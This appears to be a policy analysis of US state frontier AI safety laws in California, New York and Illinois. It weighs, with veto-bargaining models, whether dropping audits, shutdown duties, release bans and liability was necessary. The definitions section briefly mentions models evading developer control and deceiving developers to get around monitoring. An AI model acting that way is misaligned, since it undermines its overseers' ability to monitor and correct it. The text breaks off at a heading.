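# Whether Dropping Binding Provisions Was the Necessary Price of Enacting Frontier AI Laws

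## The four bills and the provisions in dispute

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, and aim to prevent mass casualties and very large property losses. With no federal law in place, three American states have passed their own: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. California's legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

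The three enacted laws are mainly transparency laws, which chiefly require developers to publish safety plans and reports and to notify the state of incidents. SB 1047 and earlier versions of New York's bill also contained the disputed binding provisions, which go beyond requiring a developer to publish information and follow its own published plan. These provisions limit what a developer may do, or expose it to outside checks or to damages. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer complies with the law and with its own plan. A shutdown duty requires a developer to keep the technical ability to switch off a model and the copies under its control. A release ban forbids deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Liability here means that a court can award damages for the harm a violation causes. Legislators dropped most of these provisions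 before enactment, and whether they had to is still disputed.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it that August, contained all four binding provisions. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a working shutdown capability before training a large model. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the definition of a covered model, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

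Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but it has no audit, shutdown duty or release ban. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, passed the state senate on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included a release ban and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers would then replace much of it. In New York, a change that the governor and the legislature agree on as a condition of signature, and enact afterwards as a separate law, is called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed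 the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with text that matches long stretches of California's word for word.

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual independent audit, which only Illinois requires, as the act's most significant departure from that template.

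As of early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force. The amended RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Whom the laws cover, and for what

The three enacted statutes define their core terms in almost the same words, so this paragraph gives only California's definitions. A *frontier model* is a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its initial training has ended. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

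Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. California's general penalty clause applies only to them, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models.

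*Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere.

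A *frontier AI framework* consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". In practice, it is a published plan explaining how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and who decides on release.

The two earlier texts defined coverage and harm differently. SB 1047 applied to models that crossed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and to expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Damage of $500 million could qualify as a "critical harm", as could an open-ended category of comparable "other grave harms". The RAISE Act of June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered certain smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs (distillation). The 2026 amendment dropped those smaller models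 but lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50, so not every change weakened the law.

### The provisions side by side

The table is based on the bill texts. The RAISE Act has two columns because the version that passed in June 2025 and the version that will take effect differ on several of the disputed points.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
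|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes ("safety and security protocol") | Yes | Yes ("safety and security protocol") | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
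| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney General may seek damages, punitive damages, penalties and injunctions | Civil penalties only; Attorney General only | Civil penalties and injunctions; Attorney General only | Civil penalties; no private suits | Civil penalties; no private suits |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | None | None | None | None |
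| Release ban | Yes | None | Yes | None based on risk; developer must file a disclosure statement | None based on risk; developer must file a disclosure statement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
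| Start date | Never in force | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The entry for audits in the June 2025 column contradicts some published accounts. Cooley writes that the original RAISE Act required a yearly audit and protected whistleblowers, and that the 2026 amendment removed both. But the New York State Senate passed print S.6953-B, which contains neither, and the amending act names that print as the law it replaces. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places the audit and the whistleblower section in earlier drafts, which probably explains the confusion. The timing affects any claim that dropping provisions was necessary for enactment, because if the audit was already gone by June, the negotiations over the governor's signature cannot have removed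 it.

The bills also differ in what counts as an incident, which the row on incident reporting does not show. Under SB 1047 and the June 2025 text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) or the failure of an important safety control if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The enacted laws use the narrower term *critical safety incident*. Theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act therefore keeps New York's 72-hour reporting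 deadline but applies it to fewer events.

SB 1047 tied its main fine to the cost of the computing power used in training. A model trained from scratch was covered only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum fine would have started at about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, the same figures as in the June 2025 RAISE Act. California's current law, SB 53, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, though fines for separate violations can add up. But SB 53 reaches further in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's large fines would have applied only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent danger to public safety, whereas a large developer can now owe a penalty for failing to publish a document.

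SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover damages, but none of the enacted laws does, and New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their acts. All the enacted laws leave other law unchanged, so a person injured by a model can still sue on any grounds existing law provides. New York's amendment also dropped the clause authorizing the Attorney General to seek an injunction, a court order to stop a violation.

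In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. It is not a licence, because the agency does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

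### Following one's own plan and meeting an outside standard

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. The law therefore does more than require transparency, though it is often treated as a transparency-only law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's requirements as disclosure and transparency obligations, which is accurate for most of them. But a developer that breaks its own framework is liable to the same penalty as one that never publishes a framework. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can now enforce commitments that were previously voluntary promises on company websites.

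The statute lets the developer decide what to promise in its framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its security for model weights and its use of outside evaluators. The developer chooses the thresholds and mitigations, and may change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The section does not require the developer to hire outside evaluators. A framework can describe an approach that makes little use of them, and the report on each new model need only state the extent of their involvement.

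Suppose a company's framework commits it to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until a specified safeguard is in place. Releasing such a model without the safeguard would violate SB 53. If the framework had never contained that commitment, the same release could be lawful under SB 53, so long as the company followed the plan it did have and reported truthfully. Under SB 1047 or the June 2025 RAISE Act, the release would have been illegal if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it complied with the company's plan, and a court would have made the final decision on what was unreasonable. SB 1047 listed the quality of a developer's protocol, and how faithfully the developer followed it, as relevant but not conclusive in determining whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It also provided for comparison with the protocols of developers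 of similarly powerful models.

Whether a duty is set by the developer or externally is a separate question from who checks compliance. The Illinois audit uses an outside auditor, but much of the audit concerns compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. Such an audit can reveal that a developer failed to keep its commitments, but it gives the state no power to demand better ones. A release ban sets an external standard but doesn't necessarily provide for anyone to test compliance before release.

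The preambles of the enacted laws mention an outside standard of conduct. California and New York both found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but neither made that care a legal duty.

### Three positions on the concessions

Supporters of the enacted laws argue that the concessions were necessary because nothing stronger could have become law. They add that a modest statute gives later legislatures something to build on. Wiener's experience fits this view, since the governor vetoed his bill with all four binding provisions and later signed his bill without them.

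Critics respond that legislators conceded more than they needed to, and that a weak first law makes a stronger one harder to pass because governors and companies can treat the matter as settled. Their most concrete evidence is the Illinois act, which made an independent audit a legal requirement less than a year after California enacted a law without one.

A third view is that the concessions were not a sacrifice, because disclosure was the better policy from the start. John Bailey takes this view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

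## How to tell whether a concession was necessary

Saying that legislators had to drop a provision means that someone with the power to stop the bill would otherwise have stopped it. Political scientists analyse such claims with a model of take-it-or-leave-it offers, in which one side writes a bill and the other either accepts it or keeps the existing law. The model gives "necessary" an exact meaning and explains how supporters and critics can reach opposite conclusions about the same signed law.

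### The strictest bill a governor would sign

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, devised the model to explain local public spending. One of their examples was Oregon, where a school district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a legal formula allowed. If the voters refused, the district could spend only the formula amount. Officials who wanted the largest possible budget could therefore propose the largest one that a majority preferred to the formula amount, even if a typical voter would have liked a smaller one best. The lower the formula amount, the larger the budget voters were willing to accept.

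A governor deciding whether to sign a bill is in the position of those voters. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the research that grew out of this idea. Applied to AI laws, the basic model places each law on a line of strictness from 0 (no duties) to 1 (the strictest law anyone has proposed). The governor's ideal law is at *g*, and the fallback, the law that stays in force if the bill fails, is at *q*. She prefers whichever of any two laws is closer to *g*.

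If *q* is below *g*, she accepts a stricter bill *b* as long as it overshoots her ideal by no more than the fallback falls short of it:

*b* − *g* ≤ *g* − *q*, which means *b* ≤ 2*g* − *q*.

She therefore signs anything from *q* up to 2*g* − *q*. If the fallback is at or above her ideal, she signs nothing stricter.

Other people can stop a bill too, such as a committee chair who controls the calendar. In this report, a blocking actor is anyone whose refusal stops a bill, and the enactable limit is the strictest bill that every blocking actor would accept rather than keep the fallback. If there are several blocking actors, the most reluctant one sets the limit. Where legislators can override a veto, the governor can block only bills without enough votes for an override. A concession was necessary if the bill would have exceeded the enactable limit without it.

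Suppose that no law is in force, so *q* = 0, and the governor signs a bill of strictness 0.2. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are invented. If her ideal is 0.1, then 0.2 was the most she would accept, and every concession that brought the bill down to that level was necessary. If her ideal is 0.3, she would have signed a bill of 0.6, and the legislature got only a third of the strictness it could have had. An observer who knows only that she signed cannot tell which of these ideals she holds.

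A governor's limit is evidently at least as high as the bill she signs, and a veto gives an upper bound. If she had vetoed a bill of 0.8 before signing one of 0.2, her limit would lie between the two. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signature on SB 53 bound his limit in the same way, provided that his views did not change in the year between them. Supporters and critics disagree about where in that range the limit lay.

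Cameron and McCarty show that a governor who seldom vetoes bills may still have influence over them. If everyone knew everyone else's preferences, legislators would never send a bill that was going to fail. There would be no vetoes, but the governor's power would still shape every bill before it arrived.

If legislators wanted a strict law and knew the strictest version the governor would sign, they would have asked for exactly that. Critics who think legislators conceded too much therefore have to explain why they did. Perhaps the legislators misjudged the governor, or perhaps they did not want a stricter law themselves, in which case the obstacle was in the legislature.

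### What a first law does to the next one

Once a law is in force, it becomes the fallback if the next bill fails. The governor whose ideal is 0.3 would have signed a bill as strict as 0.6 when there was no law. With a law of 0.2 in force, the strictest bill she will sign is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. Her view of strict laws has not changed, but refusing the new bill now leaves her with a tolerable law instead of none. This is the critics' lost-leverage argument in formal terms. Her ideal would have to rise to 0.4 for the limit to return to 0.6.

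| Governor's ideal | Strictest bill she signs if there is no law | Strictest bill she signs if a law of 0.2 is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Nothing stricter than 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Nothing stricter than 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The row for 0.1 is awkward for supporters of the enacted laws because it describes the governor for whom the concessions were necessary. A law of 0.2 is already stricter than she would like, so she will sign nothing stronger until her ideal has more than doubled. Supporters who hold both that nothing stronger could have passed and that the law is a base to build on are therefore assuming that the governor will change her mind a great deal or be replaced. The critics' argument depends on preferences staying roughly the same, because a loss of 0.2 in the limit will not matter for long if governors' views on AI are changing fast.

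An accident could also raise the limit without changing anyone's ideal, by making the existing law look like a failure. Suppose the governor at 0.3 comes to see the political harm of keeping the law of 0.2 as equal to another 0.2 of distance from her ideal. She will then sign a bill of 0.6 again.

Whether legislators should wait for a better moment depends on how likely it is to come and how long the later law would last. Suppose the governor's ideal is 0.1 today, with a probability *r* that it will be 0.3 next year. If legislators enact 0.2 now, they gain a year of that law. If her ideal then rises, they can get only 0.4, instead of the 0.6 they could have had by waiting. If it does not rise, they end up with 0.2 either way. Count a law's value as its strictness times the years it is in force, and let next year's law last *T* years. Enacting now gains 0.2 and loses 0.2 × *r* × *T* on average,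 so waiting is better only if *r* × *T* is greater than 1. If *r* is 0.5, next year's law would have to last more than two years. If *r* is 0.1, it would have to last more than ten. The calculation ignores any further rounds of amendment, which would weaken the case for waiting if legislators could use them to recover the lost strictness.

*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zápal, 2022) surveys research on this kind of bargaining. The models it covers have an endogenous status quo, meaning that the outcome of one round determines what happens if the next round ends without agreement. The model closest to the critics' argument is in *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017), where a proposer is unsure who will hold power later. She should take less than she could get today if the future proposer and the future veto holder are likely to be aligned, whether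 for reform or against it. Otherwise she should take as much as she can get now, so the advice to hold back depends on an accurate forecast of who will be in office.

Legislators who might face opponents later may have reason to pass a moderate law, because conceding something at the start can make the rest harder to undo. Suppose 0 represents no law and a governor's ideal is 0.3. She dislikes a law of 0.6 exactly as much as no law, so a hostile legislature could get her to accept full repeal. If the law stood at 0.4, she would accept a cut to 0.2 but no further. Eraslan and colleagues discuss this kind of strategic moderation in their coverage of models that treat policies as points in a space.

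Governors can look ahead as well. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, find that bargainers whose preferences change over time disagree more often than they would if the fallback were fixed. In their 2010 draft, two players must both consent to any change, and each rejects some changes she currently favours because the other might later refuse to reverse them. Their example is a fiscal conservative who resists extra spending in a recession, fearing that liberals will block a return to fiscal discipline afterwards. Even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future. Dziuda and Loeper (2018) found in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* that the effect grows with the volatility of the policy environment and the degree of consensus the rules require.

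Few policy areas are more volatile than AI, so this kind of caution probably lowers the enactable limit below what the simple formula gives. An automatic expiry date (a sunset clause) may get around this problem. In the 2010 draft, such a clause raises overall welfare under fairly mild conditions, because agreeing now no longer weakens anyone's position later. A governor who would veto a permanent audit duty might sign one that lapsed after three years. In that case, dropping the duty altogether would have been unnecessary, even though the permanent version could not have passed.

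### Necessary and prudent

A bill's sponsors have to guess how much the governor will accept, and a cautious sponsor may give up something the governor would have accepted. Such a concession is unnecessary, but it may still be prudent given what the sponsor knew at the time.

Suppose a bill has a 0.9 chance of being signed without audits and a 0.6 chance with them. Assume for now that a veto leaves the sponsor with nothing. If the weaker law is worth 1 and the stronger one is worth *S*, dropping audits has an expected value of 0.9 and keeping them has an expected value of 0.6 × *S*. The sponsor should drop them unless the stronger law is worth more than 1.5 times the weaker one. A reasonable sponsor could therefore drop audits even though the bill would probably have been signed with them.

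A failed bill usually has some value, because the sponsor can try again. If a second attempt is worth 0.5, the bill without audits has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The bill with audits is worth 0.6 × *S* + 0.4 × 0.5, and the two are equal when *S* is 1.25. A good chance of a second attempt therefore makes it easier to justify keeping the audits. An advocate who accepts the lost-leverage argument would also value the weaker law less because it damages later bargaining. A reduction of one fifth would lower the original threshold from 1.5 to 1.2.

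People who think disclosure is the better policy put *S* at 1 or lower. They think dropping audits was right whether or not the governor would have signed a bill that required them, so evidence about what she would have signed cannot settle their disagreement with the critics.

Cameron and McCarty analyse a similar gamble, in which the legislature does not know which of two kinds of executive it faces. With the numbers used earlier, a reluctant governor will sign a bill no stricter than 0.2, and a willing one will sign a bill as strict as 0.6. A legislature that values laws in proportion to their strictness should send the 0.6 bill unless it thinks the chance of facing the reluctant governor, and so of a veto, is above two-thirds. A sponsor who sends the weaker bill when the risk of a veto is much lower must either value the extra provisions less than this assumes or be especially averse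 to leaving the state without a law.

Whether a concession was prudent depends on what sponsors knew when they made it. If another state enacts an audit requirement a year later, that may show that the limit on what could pass was higher than they thought, but not that they should have known this at the time.

### Where the model can mislead

Bills are packages of provisions, which a single scale from lax to strict doesn't capture. Suppose a published framework is worth 3 points to the governor, while an annual audit subtracts 1 point, a shutdown duty 1.5 and liability for damages 2.5. She signs any bill that scores zero or more. A bill with the framework and all three other provisions scores -2, so she vetoes it. The legislature could raise the score to 0.5 by dropping liability alone, or by keeping liability and dropping both the audit and the shutdown duty. Dropping the audit was therefore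 necessary only if liability stayed in. A legislature that dropped all three conceded more than it had to, but nobody could identify one of the deletions as the mistake.

Cameron and McCarty think most predictions of the simpler models would still hold in several dimensions. They leave open what happens when the players also try to influence one another's beliefs. Governors and legislators can also trade across bills. For example, a governor might sign an AI law in return for help with the budget. Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left such trades out.

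Legislators sometimes send the executive a popular bill because they expect a veto and want to persuade voters that the executive is out of touch. Cameron and McCarty describe a model of this behavior, the "blame game" model by Tim Groseclose and McCarty. Such a bill can be far stricter than anything the executive would sign, so its veto shows only that the strictest enactable bill was weaker, possibly by a wide margin. The model predicts more of these vetoes in election years, and when voters believe that the executive's views are close to their own. It fits best where rival parties or factions control the two branches. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in California and New York, so a staged veto is a less likely explanation there, though factions within a party can also stage one.

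Governors can also mislead through vetoes. In one model in Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a president vetoes bills to change what Congress believes about him. He may reject a bill that he prefers to the existing law, because a reputation for toughness will get him a milder one. The governor whose ideal is 0.3 likes a bill of 0.6 no better than having no law, so if she expects the legislature to return with 0.2, she vetoes the first bill and waits. Onlookers would wrongly conclude that 0.6 could not have been enacted.

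How often an executive vetoes a bill he prefers to existing law depends on whether the bill is likely to come back. Cameron and McCarty describe a case where the executive somewhat prefers a strict bill to existing law but would like a milder bill better still. He signs the strict bill immediately only if a veto has at least a 60 percent chance of ending negotiations for good. Important bills tend to return after a veto because they have powerful advocates. A veto of a prominent AI bill is therefore weaker evidence of what the governor would ultimately have accepted than a veto of an obscure one.

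Most tests of these models use data on American presidents. Cameron and McCarty report that the better-designed studies repeatedly and substantially support the models, but they list the fifty states as a field researchers had yet to exploit. Applying the models to two or three governors can help us reason carefully about the cases, but it can't be expected to yield a number for *g*.

### Evidence that can locate the limit

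The most direct evidence is what people who can block a bill say they will accept, in a veto message, a letter to the sponsor or a list of conditions for signature. Their promises deserve more weight than their threats. Cameron and McCarty explain why using a model by Steven Matthews. In it, an executive who would accept the legislature's favourite bill may say so openly, while all the others issue the same veto threat, and some of them are bluffing. A governor who says she would sign a bill with audits has little reason to pretend, whereas one who says she would veto it may be hoping for a better offer. New York's chapter amendments record what a governor obtained in return for her signature, but she might have settled for less.

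It also matters who asked for a deletion. If the governor's office demanded it as a condition of signing, the claim that it was necessary has real support, though the office may have been bluffing. If a company asked for it, someone also has to show that an actor with the power to block the bill would have taken the company's side, because a company cannot veto a bill. If the sponsor removed the provision before anyone with blocking power had objected, the record can show at most that the deletion was prudent.

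Comparing states is useful when the same provision passes in one and fails in another. Illinois enacted an audit requirement, so at least one governor was willing to sign one even though companies could lobby there too. But Newsom or Hochul might have decided differently from Pritzker, and Illinois acted after two other states had already required developers to write and publish frameworks, which may have made an audit seem a smaller step. The comparison is most persuasive when the bills are nearly identical, the governors have similar politics and the votes are close together in time. A failure elsewhere needs the same scrutiny, since a bill can die because the session ran out of time.

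Timing can rule out some explanations. The RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the bill reached Hochul, so the removal was not a change she obtained after receiving the bill. She might still have influenced it, because legislators who expect a veto make concessions in advance. The removal counts as a concession to her only if the sponsors made it because they expected her to object.

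## California: the 2024 veto and the 2025 amendments

For about six weeks in the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 included a requirement for annual independent audits. If Newsom would have signed the bill with that requirement, dropping at least this provision may have been unnecessary. So it matters who removed it and what role the governor's office played.

### What Wiener had already given up in 2024

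SB 1047 was already a compromise before it reached the governor. In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Wiener for a list of changes as a condition of its support. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a version that met many of these requests. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office for overseeing developers, but kept a Board of Frontier Models. They removed perjury charges for false safety certifications. They required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause it. They also barred the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent danger.

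The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the full membership of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate's 30 votes were enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so Newsom could treat his as final.

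Industry opposition stayed broad despite the amendments. According to San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to the bill. The August amendments are poor evidence of what Newsom required, because they reflected what one company wanted and he vetoed the bill anyway.

### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's veto message, which a California legislative committee analysis quoted at length in July 2025, criticized how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, such as in high-risk settings or critical decisions, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" when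 a large system performed them. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about where the technology was heading.

Two explanations of the veto fit these passages. Newsom may have been willing to accept binding duties and objected only to this bill's scope. Or he may have been unwilling to impose any binding duties on AI companies and found the scope easier to criticize.

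Several sentences in Newsom's veto message suggest that his real objection was to the bill's scope. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for proactive guardrails and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He thought a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. A governor who opposed every binding duty had no need to write any of this, although it is easy to include friendly words in a veto message. In the passages the committee quoted, he did not mention audits, the shutdown duty or damages.

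SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is harder to reconcile with that account. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, adds a test of the developer's revenue, and also makes no distinction between high-risk and ordinary uses. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) includes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that raised part of this problem. They argued that small developers can also build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. If selection by size had been the decisive flaw in SB 1047, it should have troubled Newsom in SB 53 as well.

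The most likely explanation for the veto is the combination of SB 1047's scope and its strictness. A crude threshold could do more harm under SB 1047 than under a disclosure law, because a company covered by mistake might have had to hold back a product or pay damages, rather than just write some documents. If so, Newsom might have signed a bill with strict duties and a better-aimed scope, but the legislature never sent him one.

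*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an early September 2025 article in Transformer, explains the veto more bluntly, saying that Newsom gave in to industry pressure. If that is right, the reasons in his veto message are a weak guide to what he would have signed, and the strength of companies' objections to each duty would be a better one.

### The experts Newsom appointed

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June 2025.

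The group described its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted companies to be open about how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders to check companies' claims. It also wanted a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for employees who raise concerns. It cited tobacco companies as a warning because they had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also cited energy companies, whose simulations had predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm, and thought independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

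In the passages the committee reprinted, the working group called outside risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds and so notice different problems, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. The group also reported that people who commented on its draft in March 2025 had warned that outside evaluation was an immature field, without agreed standards and with poor access to the models.

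The group said much less about liability, and Transformer noted that it did not seriously discuss the subject. In one passage that the committee quoted, the group did suggest that companies might reduce their exposure to lawsuits if they could show good practice under a disclosure and verification regime. Legislators could therefore quote the governor's own experts at length to support outside checks, but could find little in their work to support reviving SB 1047's damages clause.

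Such a legislator would still have been applying the report a little too broadly. The group's points about scale and diversity support having thousands of outsiders probe a model for dangerous behavior, from which the public can learn something about the model. Only its point about independence clearly supports having an auditor check whether a company complies with its own plan, and the public learns about the company from that check, not the model.

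### The case for disclosure first

The working group's report appeals to people who think disclosure was the right policy in itself. They start from how little anyone knows about the harms frontier models will cause. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Companies hold most of the existing evidence. Requiring them to publish their plans and report incidents reveals that evidence at a modest cost, and legislators can then aim stricter rules at the dangers that turn out to be real.

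Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the three groups that sponsored SB 53, called this "evidence-generating policy" in an interview with San Francisco Public Press. Unlike Bailey's point that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules, this argument would hold even if the technology stopped changing, as long as nobody had yet measured the harms.

One reply is that waiting is also risky. According to the same passage of Bengio's report, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. But this reply only restates the dilemma, since nobody knows how likely such a leap is.

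A better reply is that evidence is thin, but some duties would produce more of it. The working group wrote that the value of transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have". A company can't disclose a danger it hasn't found, and it has little incentive to look hard for one. Outside checks can supply the missing information. Thin evidence is therefore a poor reason to drop an independent audit, though it does justify hesitating over a release ban, which requires someone to judge now which risks are unreasonable.

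Defenders of disclosure can argue that auditing a company's compliance with its plan would reveal broken promises but little about the risks themselves, and that there were hardly any qualified auditors in 2025. Both points are fair, but they concern what an auditor should examine and when the duty should start, and a start date several years away would deal with the shortage. The case for requiring disclosure first is strong against much of SB 1047 but weak against the audit that a committee added to SB 53.

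### How the audit got into SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiPlex's legislative record, *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025). The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, almost three weeks before the working group's final report, so the vote is not evidence that senators supported the duties Wiener later took from the report. As late as July, the bill's official subject was CalCompute (a planned public computing cluster for researchers), foundation models and whistleblowers.

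The version of 8 July required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, then called a safety and security protocol, and to report incidents. It left the penalty amount blank. Wiener had omitted all four binding provisions from his own text before anyone began to bargain over it. He may have done so because he expected another veto, or because the governor's experts had provided a plan that Newsom would find hard to reject.

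On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired, approved the bill 10–0 with amendments that Wiener had accepted. Most of them made it stricter. The committee lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. (San Francisco Public Press dates this change to 5 September, but the marked-up text in the California Legislature's July analysis already contains it.) Developers would also have to publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous and disclose whether they could shut down the copies under their control. One amendment loosened the bill by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller firms.

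The committee also added the audit. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own plan, and whether any part of the plan was too vague to judge compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary. The auditor would have had to employ or hire at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models, and to send the Attorney General a short summary within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

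This was a light audit, since a bad report would not have stopped a release. Adding the question about vagueness was still useful, because a developer can comply with almost any plan it writes loosely enough.

Committee staff defended the audit by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged the shortage of auditors but argued that a fixed date four years away would create demand for them. They also cited New York's RAISE Act, which they believed both houses had just passed with an audit requirement. However, they had linked to an earlier print of the bill, and the version that passed had no such requirement.

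### When the audit went out

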